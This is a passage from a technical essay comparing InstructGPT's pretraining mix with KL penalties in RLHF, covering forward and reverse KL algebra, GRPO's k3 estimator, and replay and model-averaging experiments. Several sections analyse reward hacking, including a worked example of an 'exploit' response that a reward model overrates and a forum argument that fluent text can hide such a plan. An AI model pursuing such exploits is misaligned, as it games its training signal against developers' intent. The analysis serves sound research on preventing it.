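The belief that text-davinci-003 used the mix is therefore an inference from the InstructGPT paper. Fu, Peng and Khot (2022), in *拆解追溯 GPT-3.5 各项能力的起源*, an essay on where the abilities of OpenAI's models came from, also inferred it from the model's behaviour. They wrote that text-davinci-003 had regained some of the ability to learn from examples in the prompt that text-davinci-002 had lost, "presumably because it tunes the model with LM mix-in". This fits the InstructGPT results, in which the mix restored few-shot scores. But OpenAI used reinforcement learning only for text-davinci-003, so comparing the two models can't isolate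 the effect of the mix. Fu and colleagues also judged that ChatGPT, another model trained with human feedback and released in the same month, had lost nearly all of that ability. This means that either ChatGPT was trained without the mix or the mix didn't preserve the ability.

### The case for treating the two as one

It would matter little whether text-davinci-003 used the mix if an ordinary KL penalty had the same effect, and there is a reasonable case that it does. Both terms pull the policy back toward a model of human text, and both are KL divergences. They differ in direction, which Lambert attributes to where the samples come from. In practice, if training moves the policy only a short way, many restraints could also be tuned to work, perhaps including PPO's clip with no KL penalty.

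InstructGPT's sweeps of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ count against this, since a larger KL penalty couldn't replace the mix there, but they don't explain why.

Forum discussion has mostly concerned what the KL penalty can prevent. The LessWrong question *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* asks whether this kind of restraint explains why language models seemed less prone to bizarre solutions than older game-playing systems. The questioner suggests that a policy which may change its action probabilities only slightly is unlikely to adopt a wildly unexpected plan unless similar plans have worked for it before. A more sceptical commenter replies that the penalty works mostly from sentence to sentence, so it prevents gibberish but puts little restraint on long-term plans. The model could write "long beautiful paragraphs whose natural conclusion" is blatant reward hacking. Both positions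 are partly right, and the algebra shows when each one holds.

### The mix as a KL divergence

The derivation for the supervised loss carries over to the pretraining term. If $q$ is the distribution of pretraining text, from which the passages $z$ come, and $H(q)$ is its entropy, then the third term of InstructGPT's objective is

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}[\log \pi_\theta(z)] = -\gamma\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta) - \gamma H(q)$$

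The last part is a constant with no gradient. Adding the pretraining mix is therefore exactly the same as penalising the forward KL from the data to the policy, with weight $\gamma$. In this sense the mix *is* a KL penalty. It is not the KL penalty that Ziegler and colleagues used, and the differences show up when both are split into tokens:

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{z_{<t} \sim q}\Big[\text{KL}\big(q(\cdot \mid z_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid z_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

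$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi}\Big[\text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Each formula compares two distributions over the next token across a set of contexts, where a context is all the text before that token.

| | Pretraining mix | KL penalty in InstructGPT |
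|---|---|---|
| Direction | Forward | Reverse |
| Policy compared with | Pretraining text | The frozen supervised model |
| Contexts | Openings of web pages, books and other documents | Customers' prompts, each with part of the policy's own response |
| Gradient | From the log-probability of given tokens | From a charge on sampled tokens, passed through PPO's advantages and clip |

The second row may partly explain why InstructGPT could beat GPT-3 on some public tests. A penalty on distance from a frozen model is smallest when the policy equals that model, so it can't push the policy to predict text better than that model does. But the pretraining loss keeps falling as the policy predicts text better, down to the entropy of the text.

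The same difference would remain if a developer computed the KL penalty on pretraining passages, with GPT-3 as the reference. A likelihood loss teaches the policy the patterns in whatever text the developer supplies, including text that GPT-3 would rarely have written. A KL penalty on those passages would instead preserve GPT-3's predictions about them, even where they are wrong.

The gradients differ in how they treat a response that the policy has almost stopped giving. Suppose that a softmax over adjustable scores, called logits, sets the policy's probabilities in one context. For an outcome $v$, write $\pi_v$ for its probability under the policy and $p_v$ for its probability under the distribution that the policy should resemble. The derivatives with respect to the logit of $v$ are

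$$\text{forward:}\;\; \pi_v - p_v, \qquad\qquad \text{reverse:}\;\; \pi_v\left[\log\frac{\pi_v}{p_v} - \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)\right]$$

In the earlier case, two responses had probability 0.5 each, and the policy has moved to 0.999 and 0.001. For the neglected response, the forward derivative is $-0.499$ and the reverse derivative is about $-0.007$, so gradient descent on forward KL pulls that response back about 70 times as strongly as gradient descent on reverse KL. The reverse derivative is small because $\pi_v$ multiplies it. A penalty averaged over the policy's own samples includes almost no samples of a response that the policy almost never gives.

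### How web text can affect answers to prompts

The third row of the table, on contexts, implies that the mix can leave the best responses to prompts unchanged. Suppose a policy is stored as a lookup table with separate parameters for every context, and no context from the pretraining passages ever occurs while the policy is answering a prompt. The training objective then splits into two sums with no shared parameters, one containing the reward and the KL penalty and the other containing the pretraining loss. For any $\gamma$, the best responses to prompts are therefore the same as those the policy would have learned without the mix.

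A real language model uses the same weights in every context, so an update that improves its prediction of web pages can also change its answers. The mix can affect responses to prompts only through those shared weights, except where the pretraining contexts overlap with the prompts. Some overlap is likely, because many web pages contain a question followed by an answer. On such a page, the mix trains the policy directly toward the posted answer, which may be a common misconception.

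How far the effect spreads depends on what the network has learned to share across inputs, so algebra alone can't determine it. InstructGPT's results suggest the spread was incomplete, since the mix had much less effect on responses to instructions than on text without them.

Similarly, the KL penalty can protect an ability that the prompts don't exercise, but only through shared weights, and in InstructGPT that protection was often poor.

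### When they agree: small changes

The two penalties do become the same under certain conditions. Let $\theta_0$ be the weights at the start of reinforcement learning, which are also the weights of the reference model, and let $\delta = \theta - \theta_0$ be the change since then. For a set of contexts $C$, the *Fisher information matrix* measures how strongly a small change in the weights alters the model's predictions there:

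$$F_C = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\,\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid c)}\left[\nabla \log \pi_{\theta_0}(v \mid c)\,\nabla \log \pi_{\theta_0}(v \mid c)^{\top}\right]$$

A KL divergence between two nearly identical distributions has no first-order term. It is zero when they are equal and rises on either side, and its second-order term is the same in both directions. The ordinary KL penalty is therefore approximately

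$$\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F_{\text{prompt}}\,\delta$$

where $F_{\text{prompt}}$ sums over the tokens of a response. The pretraining loss needs one more term, because the model at the start isn't a perfect predictor of the text:

$$\gamma\,\text{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \approx \text{constant} + \gamma\, g^{\top}\delta + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F_{\text{web}}\,\delta$$

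Here $g$ is the gradient of the pretraining loss at $\theta_0$. If the reference model predicted the text perfectly, $g$ would be zero and the Fisher matrix in the quadratic term would be exact. Otherwise, $g$ gives the policy a direction in which to improve, and the Fisher matrix only approximates the curvature.

If the contexts coincide, the reference model equals the data distribution, and $\beta$ equals $\gamma$, the two expressions differ only in the direction of the KL divergence. Direction makes almost no difference when the policy stays close to the reference model. If the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each, a policy that gives them 0.55 and 0.45 has a reverse KL of 0.00501 and a forward KL of 0.00503. For a policy that gives them 0.99 and 0.01, the values are 0.64 and 1.61.

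In InstructGPT neither of the first two conditions held. The contexts alone can explain why a larger $\beta$ might fail where a larger $\gamma$ succeeds. Consider a model with only two weights. Changing either one by 1 raises the expected reward by 1. Both affect responses to prompts, but only the first affects predictions on web text. In the notation above, $F_{\text{prompt}}$ has 1 and 1 on its diagonal, $F_{\text{web}}$ has 1 and 0, and $g$ is zero. If the vector $a$ holds the reward gained per unit of change in each weight, the best change is

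$$\delta^{*} = \left(\beta F_{\text{prompt}} + \gamma F_{\text{web}}\right)^{-1} a, \qquad a = (1, 1)$$

and three settings of the weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ give:

| $\beta$ | $\gamma$ | Change in first weight | Change in second weight | Reward gained | Rise in pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.005 |

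The tenfold KL penalty preserves performance on web text as well as the mix does, but it does so by preventing nearly all learning. The mix still allows the second weight to change in ways that increase reward. InstructGPT's sweeps showed the same pattern.

The example depends on the model having a harmless way to earn reward. If only the first weight had raised the reward, the mix would have reduced the reward as much as the penalty did. InstructGPT's results suggest that its training had considerable room to raise the reward without doing harm, at least on the two tests in the sweeps.

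### When they differ: large changes

Reward exploitation usually involves a large change, in which the policy often gives a response that the reference model almost never gives, so the small-change formulas don't apply. A cleaner comparison applies both penalties to the same contexts, with the same distribution $p$ to stay close to, and finds which policy maximizes each objective. This setup favors the claim that the two are equivalent, since they then differ only in the direction of the KL divergence. It is also closer to mixing in answers sampled from the reference model than to mixing in web pages.

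With reverse KL, the objective for one prompt is $\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, p)$. Setting its derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to sum to 1, gives

$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{p(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $\exp(r/\beta)$ plays the part of the evidence, and $\pi^{*}$ is the posterior. The objective itself can be rewritten as

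$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{*}) + \beta \log Z$$

so that training amounts to approximating the posterior, a procedure that statisticians call variational inference. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward is a perfect measure of what people want. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the penalty has a principled justification and isn't a mere hack.

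That conclusion depends partly on what the model is for. Someone who wants one best answer has no reason to object to a policy that always gives it, and a developer who values variety could add it to the reward. The Bayesian reading is more persuasive when the reward is unreliable. A very high score from an unreliable reward is evidence that a response is good, but it may not be enough if the response was extremely improbable to begin with.

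With forward KL, the objective is $\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) + \gamma \sum_y p(y)\log \pi(y)$, leaving out a constant. The best policy is now

$$\pi^{*}(y) = \frac{\gamma\,p(y)}{\lambda - r(y)}$$

where $\lambda$ is a number larger than every reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. This isn't Bayesian updating in the same sense. Under reverse KL, the relative odds of two responses depend only on their own prior probabilities and rewards. Under forward KL they also depend on $\lambda$, and so on every other response available.

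Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. Under the reference model, an ordinary answer has probability 0.9 and earns a reward of 0. A good answer has probability 0.099 and earns 1. An exploit, which the reward model badly overrates, has probability 0.001 and earns 10.

| Response | Reference model | Reward | Reverse KL, $\beta = 5$ | Forward KL, $\gamma = 5$ | Forward KL, $\gamma = 11.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
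| Ordinary answer | 0.900 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.450 | 0.886 |
| Good answer | 0.099 | 1 | 0.118 | 0.055 | 0.107 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 10 | 0.007 | 0.496 | 0.007 |

Reverse KL multiplies the exploit's prior probability of 0.001 by $e^{10/5}$, or 7.39, and divides the result by $Z = 1.028$, which gives 0.007. For forward KL with the same weight, $\lambda$ is about 10.01. This is so close to the exploit's reward of 10 that the denominator is only about 0.01, and the exploit makes up half of all responses. The good answer becomes rarer than it was under the reference model, even though its reward is higher than the ordinary answer's.

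Forward and reverse KL measure different things, so giving them equal weights doesn't make the comparison fair. With $\gamma$ at about 11.4, forward KL also holds the exploit to 0.007, and the two policies are then very similar. So the example doesn't show that forward KL is always weaker.

### The price of a rare response

The lasting difference lies in what determines the charge. Suppose that the policy moves a tiny amount of probability from the ordinary answer, $o$, to the exploit, $e$. The penalty rises, per unit of probability moved, by

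$$\text{reverse:}\;\; \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_e}{p_e} - \log\frac{\pi_o}{p_o}\right], \qquad\qquad \text{forward:}\;\; \gamma\left[\frac{p_o}{\pi_o} - \frac{p_e}{\pi_e}\right]$$

Shifting probability toward the exploit improves the objective as long as the marginal penalty is below the difference in reward, which is 10. For a policy that gives the exploit half the time, forward KL with $\gamma = 5$ has a marginal penalty of exactly 10, so a small shift in either direction brings no improvement. The marginal penalty under reverse KL with $\beta = 5$ is about 34.5, so the objective improves much more if the policy gives the exploit less often.

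Reverse KL's marginal penalty on the exploit contains $\log(1/p_e)$, which grows without limit as the exploit becomes rarer under the reference model. In forward KL's marginal penalty, the exploit's probability under the reference model appears only in $p_e/\pi_e$. Once the policy gives the exploit more often than the reference model does, that ratio lies between 0 and 1, so the exploit's rarity can change the marginal penalty by no more than $\gamma$. The rest comes from taking probability away from the ordinary answer, because forward KL penalizes the policy for neglecting what the reference model or the data would have produced.

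The next table makes the exploit rarer and gives the spare probability to the ordinary answer.

| Exploit's probability under the reference model | Reverse KL, $\beta = 5$ | Forward KL, $\gamma = 5$ | Forward KL, $\gamma = 11.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | $7.2 \times 10^{-3}$ | 0.50 | $7.2 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| $10^{-6}$ | $7.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0.49 | $7.6 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $10^{-9}$ | $7.2 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.49 | $7.6 \times 10^{-9}$ |

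Under forward KL with $\gamma = 5$, an exploit that the reference model would give once in a billion responses does about as well as one that it would give once in a thousand. With $\gamma = 11.4$, the exploit stays rare. The change comes at a threshold, which for a very rare exploit is

$$\gamma_{\min} = \left[\sum_{y \neq e} \frac{p(y)}{r(e) - r(y)}\right]^{-1}$$

The threshold is an average of the reward gaps between the exploit and the other responses, and here it equals 9.9. Above it, taking probability from ordinary answers lowers the objective by more than the exploit's extra reward raises it. Below it, the exploit ends up with a substantial share of the probability, however improbable it was at the start.

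A developer who wants to rely on forward KL therefore needs a weight above the largest reward gap any exploit could create, and usually can't know that gap in advance. Suppose the exploit has a reference probability of one in a million and earns 20 instead of 10. The threshold rises to 19.9. With $\gamma = 11.4$, the policy now produces the exploit 43% of the time, compared with about 0.005% under reverse KL with $\beta = 5$.

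A reverse KL penalty also fails if the exploit's reward is high enough. The exploit reaches half of all responses when its reward is about $\beta \log(1/p_e)$. With $\beta = 5$, that is about 35 for an exploit with probability 0.001 and about 69 for one with probability $10^{-6}$. InstructGPT used $\beta = 0.02$, so raising an exploit's probability from one in a billion to nearly one reduces the reward by $0.02 \times 20.7$, or about 0.4 points. Measurements are needed to show how much exploitation such a weight prevents in practice.

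The same arithmetic supports the sceptical reply on LessWrong. The reverse KL penalty on a long response is a sum over tokens, and most of those tokens may add nothing to it. Suppose that at one point in its reasoning the model can either solve a problem or cheat, that the reference model would cheat once in a thousand times, and that after either choice the model writes just as the reference model would. Cheating every time then adds a penalty of $\beta \log 1000$, or $6.9\beta$, no matter how many fluent paragraphs follow. Gibberish gets a far larger penalty because every token of it is improbable under the reference model, whereas a harmful plan in good prose needn't be very improbable.

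The pretraining mix provides even less direct protection against such a plan. In the example, where the contexts are shared, its forward KL at least protects the ordinary answer. But the actual mix is computed on pretraining passages, so it doesn't measure the response to the prompt and can restrain the exploit only through shared weights.

### GRPO and a KL penalty that became a likelihood loss

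The contrast between forward and reverse KL has become less tidy since 2022, because a popular algorithm changed how it computes the KL penalty. In 2024 researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), a variant of PPO. It needs no value network. For each prompt it samples a group of responses and scores each one against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

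The other change concerns the place of the KL penalty. InstructGPT subtracted it from the reward. GRPO in its original form adds it directly to the loss and differentiates through it. Either way, training has to estimate the divergence from tokens that the policy samples. Write $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)/\pi_\theta(y_t)$ for the ratio at a sampled token. John Schulman, the lead author of PPO, compared three estimates in a 2020 note and called them k1, k2 and k3:

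$$k_1 = -\log \rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log \rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log \rho$$

GRPO uses k3, which is a good way to measure reverse KL. The average of k3 over the policy's samples is exactly the reverse KL, because the average of $\rho$ is $\sum_v \pi(v)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)/\pi(v) = 1$, which cancels the $-1$. It is also never negative, whereas k1 often is, and it tends to be less noisy.

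Its gradient is a different matter. Hold the context and the sampled token fixed and differentiate with respect to the policy's parameters. Since $\nabla \rho = -\rho\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta$,

$$\nabla k_3 = (1 - \rho)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_t)$$

Now average over tokens sampled from the current policy. The part without $\rho$ vanishes, because $\sum_v \pi(v)\,\nabla \log \pi(v) = \nabla \sum_v \pi(v) = \nabla 1 = 0$. In the other part, $\pi$ cancels:

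$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim \pi}[\nabla k_3] = -\sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(v) = \nabla\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

This is the gradient of *forward* KL at that token, even though the penalty's value measures reverse KL. It is also the gradient of a likelihood loss whose training tokens come from the reference model.

The apparent contradiction comes from the samples. The average of k3 depends on the parameters in two ways, through the formula and through the distribution from which the tokens come. Differentiating the formula alone leaves out the second. The same step applied to the other estimates gives:

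| Estimate placed in the loss | Gradient for a sampled token | Average gradient, on-policy |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ | Zero |
| k2 | $-\log \rho\;\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ | Reverse KL at each token |
| k3 | $(1 - \rho)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ | Forward KL at each token |

Two papers on these gradients are consistent with the derivation. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, warn that differentiating a KL estimate as a loss does not generally give the gradient of the KL divergence. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, describe k3 in the loss as a first-order, biased approximation to the intended penalty. "First-order" fits the table, since $1 - \rho$ is nearly equal to $-\log \rho$ when $\rho$ is close to 1.

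Far from 1, the two factors separate.

| Reference probability of the token | Policy's probability | Factor for k3, $1 - \rho$ | Factor for k2, $-\log \rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.998 | 6.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 13.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | −499 | −6.2 |

In the second and third rows, the policy often gives a token that the reference model almost never gave. The k3 factor can't exceed 1, so the push against that token would barely grow if the reference model had given it a thousand times less often. If the three answers in the earlier example were single tokens, and training used the raw rewards and exact average gradients, k3 in the loss with $\beta = 5$ would lead to the policy that exploits half the time, while subtracting the penalty from the reward would lead to the one that exploits 0.7% of the time. GRPO doesn't use raw rewards, which makes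 the difference smaller. In a group of eight responses where one exploit earns 10 and the rest earn 0, the exploit's advantage is only about 2.6.

The last row shows a practical limit to how closely k3 resembles a likelihood loss. When the policy gives a very low probability to a token that is likely under the reference model, forward KL should pull that probability up strongly. But k3 includes the token only when the policy samples it, here once in a thousand times, and then applies a factor of −499. The average is right, but with few samples there will usually be no pull and occasionally a very large one. A true likelihood loss avoids this because the training text supplies the token every time.

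The result also holds only one token at a time and only on-policy. The policy, not the reference model, generates the earlier part of each response, so this isn't the forward KL between whole responses. Tang and Munos also point out that the in-loss penalty ignores how an early token affects the divergence at later ones. When a developer makes several updates from one batch of samples, the later updates use tokens from a slightly older policy, so the part of the gradient without $\rho$ no longer averages exactly to zero.

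GRPO's penalty is closer in form to the pretraining mix than InstructGPT's KL penalty was, because its average gradient is that of a likelihood loss. But GRPO compares the policy with a frozen model's predictions on the training prompts, while the pretraining mix uses ordinary text.

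## Open models and replay experiments, 2023 and 2024

In 2023 and 2024, several groups outside OpenAI tried the pretraining mix or compared it with other ways of preserving a model's abilities. The work is now dated, because it used models that were small by the standards of 2026 and trained them against reward models. But it showed how well OpenAI's result carried over to other models, and it produced a competing method that needs no pretraining text.

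### Three teams that used the mix

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023), a study of what makes PPO stable, includes an early trial of the method. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Chinese version of LLaMA, Meta's open model, on a million instructions and then used PPO to make it more helpful and less harmful. PPO lowered its score on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, and mixing in pretraining text reduced the drop. The objective had the same form as InstructGPT's, so this is a modest replication on a much smaller model and in another language.

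Alibaba's Qwen team added a pretraining gradient to reduce the alignment tax, according to the *Qwen Technical Report* (2023). But the team found that, with its particular reward model, the KL penalty was already strong enough to counteract the tax on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. This implies that the pretraining gradient was mainly useful for code and mathematics.

The Qwen team also found that too large a weight on the pretraining loss considerably slowed learning from the reward model and eventually made the model less aligned, while too small a weight barely reduced the alignment tax. The team advises using far more pretraining data than PPO data. The report's account of PPO training gives 0.04 for $\beta$ but no value for the pretraining loss weight, so another developer would still have to search for a good range.

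The InternLM2 team, led by Shanghai AI Laboratory, added a pretraining loss to PPO to prevent *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a network loses old abilities while it learns something new. The *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) gives a weight of 0.5 for this loss, a volume of pretraining data about half that of the PPO data, and a $\beta$ of 0.01. The passage on the loss describes it as helping to preserve knowledge, but doesn't compare runs with and without it or discuss other weights, so it doesn't show how much the loss helped.

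InternLM2's weight of 0.5 and InstructGPT's 27.8 aren't directly comparable. To get the same gradient, a developer who averages the loss over a 1,000-token passage needs a weight 1,000 times as large as one who sums it. The scale of the reward matters too. Qwen normalised its rewards by a running mean, so its $\beta$ of 0.04 isn't necessarily twice as strict as InstructGPT's 0.02.

The amounts of text are harder to reconcile. Qwen called for much more pretraining data than PPO data, while InternLM2 used about half as much pretraining data as PPO data. InstructGPT drew eight pretraining passages for every response because the pretraining loss often rose with four. This favours Qwen's advice. InternLM2's smaller share might have been enough if its policy stayed closer to its starting point, or it might have had very little effect.

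### A comparison of replay with other remedies

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) compared several remedies on the same model. Most of their experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model they chose because it took little compute to train and its pretraining data was public. The public data let them test *replay*, which means training again on earlier data to keep earlier abilities.

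They first fine-tuned the model on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and then trained it against a reward model using Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness. They defined the alignment tax as the drop in test scores from the first stage to the second. The InstructGPT paper mainly compared its models with the original GPT-3, so the drop it measured could also include damage from supervised fine-tuning.

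The tests covered three kinds of ability:

- common sense and general question answering, measured by accuracy on ARC, RACE and PIQA
- reading comprehension, measured by F1 on SQuAD and DROP
- translation from French to English, measured by BLEU

The main training method was *rejection sampling fine-tuning*. In each round, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, the reward model picked the best response to each prompt, and the model trained on those responses with a supervised loss. Over ten rounds, the reward rose while performance on translation and reading comprehension kept falling. Common sense performance improved at first and then declined.

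To compare remedies, Lin and colleagues collected the winning responses from a full run and retrained the starting model on them, adding one remedy at a time. They tested the KL penalty separately, with PPO.

| Method | How it limits forgetting | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Ends training sooner | 2, 4, 6 or 8 rounds |
| Weight regularisation | Penalises changes in the weights, by absolute size (L1) or squared size (L2) | L1: 0.04 to 1; L2: 0.01 to 0.1 |
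| Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) | Restricts each change to a product of two small matrices | Ranks 16 to 512 |
| Knowledge distillation | Penalises differences between the old and new models' outputs | 0.00001 to 0.1 |
| Model averaging | Blends the old and new weights after training | Shares from 0 to 1 |
| Replay | Adds random pretraining text | 0.25 to 4 times the reward-training data |
| KL penalty (PPO) | Penalises divergence on the policy's own responses | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |

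They also tried averaging the weights during training rather than afterwards.

Each setting produces a model with a reward and a test score, and plotting one against the other gives a trade-off curve. One method is better than another if it gives higher test scores at the same reward, or higher reward at the same test scores. The best available combinations form the *Pareto front*.

All the methods that used no pretraining data reduced forgetting but also reduced the reward. Model averaging had a better trade-off curve than nearly all of them. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. In the PPO runs, a larger KL penalty prevented some forgetting, but averaging did much better. Lin and colleagues plot these comparisons as curves and don't tabulate the differences.

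The replay result is only indirect evidence about InstructGPT's method. Lin and colleagues added pretraining text to supervised training on selected responses, whereas InstructGPT added it to PPO. Lin and colleagues also set the weight of replay by changing the amount of text. A setting of 4 meant four times as much pretraining text as reward-training data, with no separate multiplier on the loss. InstructGPT's method could give the pretraining gradient more weight without using more text, so a different balance might have improved replay's curve.

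Lin and colleagues suspect that replay did poorly because the sample covered too little of the pretraining corpus. Their reward-training data contained 400 million tokens, and the largest replay setting used four times as many, or 1.6 billion of the corpus's 1.2 trillion tokens. They report this share as about 0.03% in one place and 0.01% in another, but it is actually about 0.13%.

A random sample can estimate the average pretraining loss well even if it is a tiny fraction of the corpus, so coverage alone isn't a convincing explanation. A more basic difficulty is that the pretraining loss weights each ability by how much text exercises it. If translations make up one token in 100,000, 1.6 billion tokens include only about 16,000 tokens of translation. Replaying the whole corpus would supply more examples, but translation would still make up the same small share of the loss. A developer who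 cared about translation would do better to oversample it, but that requires knowing in advance which abilities are at risk.

### How model averaging works

Model averaging combines two sets of weights, one from before reward training and one from after it. If $\theta_0$ is the earlier set and $\theta$ the later one, the averaged model has weights

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta = \theta_0 + \alpha\,\delta, \qquad \delta = \theta - \theta_0$$

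With $\alpha$ at 0.5, the model keeps half of every change that training made. The method needs no pretraining data because the earlier weights contain what the model learned from that data. It also doesn't need another training run, so a developer can try many values of $\alpha$ on one finished model. It only works if the later model started as a copy of the earlier one, because the weights of unrelated networks don't correspond.

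The small-change approximation from the previous section shows why a blend can be a good bargain. Suppose the earlier model is already near its best on some old task. Moving a fraction $\alpha$ of the way then gives approximately

$$\text{reward gained} \approx \alpha\, a^{\top}\delta, \qquad \text{rise in old-task loss} \approx \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^{\top} F_{\text{old}}\,\delta$$

where $a$ is again the reward gained per unit of change in each weight, and $F_{\text{old}}$ is the Fisher matrix on the old task. Half the change earns half the reward but does only a quarter of the damage.

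However, this doesn't explain why averaging beat the KL penalty. In the earlier two-weight example, multiplying $\beta$ by ten divided both changes by ten, which is what averaging does when $\alpha$ is 0.1. The mix also did better than averaging in that example. It gained 1.1 points of reward and raised the pretraining loss by 0.005, while averaging with $\alpha$ at 0.5 would gain 1 point and raise the loss by 0.125. Lin and colleagues' results must therefore depend on something the example leaves out.

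Their own explanation is that averaging gives the model more varied *features*, the patterns in the input that it uses to make a prediction. In their simplified classifier, each of the two models relies on $n$ features, of which they share $n_o$, and each feature can fail with probability $p$. On similar tasks, accuracy is an increasing function $F_p$ of a different quantity in each case:

$$\text{one model: } F_p\big((1-p)\sqrt{n}\big), \qquad \text{averaged: } F_p\left((1-p)\frac{\sqrt{2}\,n}{\sqrt{n+n_o}}\right)$$

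Averaging raises the quantity inside $F_p$ by 41% if the models share no features, by 15% if they share half, and not at all if they share all of them. The benefit also disappears when the tasks are unrelated, because one model's features then provide no information about the other's task.

The theory describes a linear classifier, which is much simpler than a language model, but it suggested an experiment. A transformer's early layers extract basic features, such as representations of words, that both chat and reading comprehension can use, so averaging those layers should help more than averaging later ones. Lin and colleagues divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged one block at a time. Averaging the first eight layers improved both reward and test scores, which wouldn't be expected if averaging only moved the model back toward the old one.

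They then gave each block its own averaging ratio, a method they called *heterogeneous model averaging*. To choose the ratios, they generated responses with the reward-trained model, selected about 2,000 with high rewards, and found the ratios that made those responses most probable while keeping the mean ratio fixed. This worked better than ordinary averaging, and three blocks worked slightly better than six or nine, probably because more ratios allowed more overfitting.

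For general use they recommend an $\alpha$ of 0.2, which they report reduced the tax without hurting the reward. In the formula above, 0.2 would discard four-fifths of what reward training had changed, which would probably lower the reward. They may instead use $\alpha$ for the earlier model's share. Anyone applying the recommendation would need to check which model's share $\alpha$ represents in their software.

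Later tests used two larger public models, Zephyr-7B-β and Zephyr-7B-Gemma. The Zephyr team had trained Zephyr-7B-β by *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The tests measured how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred each model's answers to its own on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of instructions.

| Model | Win rate | Reading (F1) | Common sense (accuracy) | Translation (BLEU) |
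|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| With heterogeneous averaging | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| With heterogeneous averaging | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every score rose, but most of the gains were small. Reading comprehension improved by 1.5 and 1.3 points, and common sense scores hardly changed. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so a win rate near 9% has a standard error of about one point, and the improvements in win rate could be partly noise. These tests support averaging as an addition to DPO that takes little compute, but they don't compare it with replay at this size.

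### Why few developers adopted the mix

The first obstacle was access to the data. A company that pretrains its own model can reuse its corpus, but most people who fine-tune an open model get the weights without the training text. They could substitute another dataset, as Lambert's version of the objective allows. The policy would then learn to predict the substitute text, which may not exercise the abilities it learned from the original corpus.

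Replay also increased the amount of training. At Lin and colleagues' largest setting, the final training stage processed 2 billion tokens instead of 400 million. InternLM2's ratio would have added far fewer. Averaging weights avoids this extra training and requires only some arithmetic and a test of each candidate.

The pretraining loss added another weight to tune in an algorithm that was already difficult to run. Across more than 20 PPO runs, Lin and colleagues found that a $\beta$ below 0.05 caused the model to collapse before it reached its highest reward. Collapsing models suddenly refused to answer or stopped mid-sentence. Trying five pretraining loss weights with every combination of the other settings would take five times as many runs.

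Software was a smaller obstacle, because at least two public libraries supported the mix: Microsoft's DeepSpeed-Chat, released in 2023, and the open-source project OpenRLHF. Both left the option off unless the user supplied a text dataset. The default weight was 27.8, the value OpenAI used, in DeepSpeed-Chat and 0.05 in OpenRLHF, so users who turned the option on still had to work out a suitable value.

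Many open developers were also leaving PPO behind. Lin and colleagues wrote that nearly all the latest open models on the leaderboards used rejection sampling or DPO. A developer can add pretraining text to those methods too, but the likelihood term that some researchers added to DPO had a different source. Lambert gives its general form, which for a preferred response $y_w$ is

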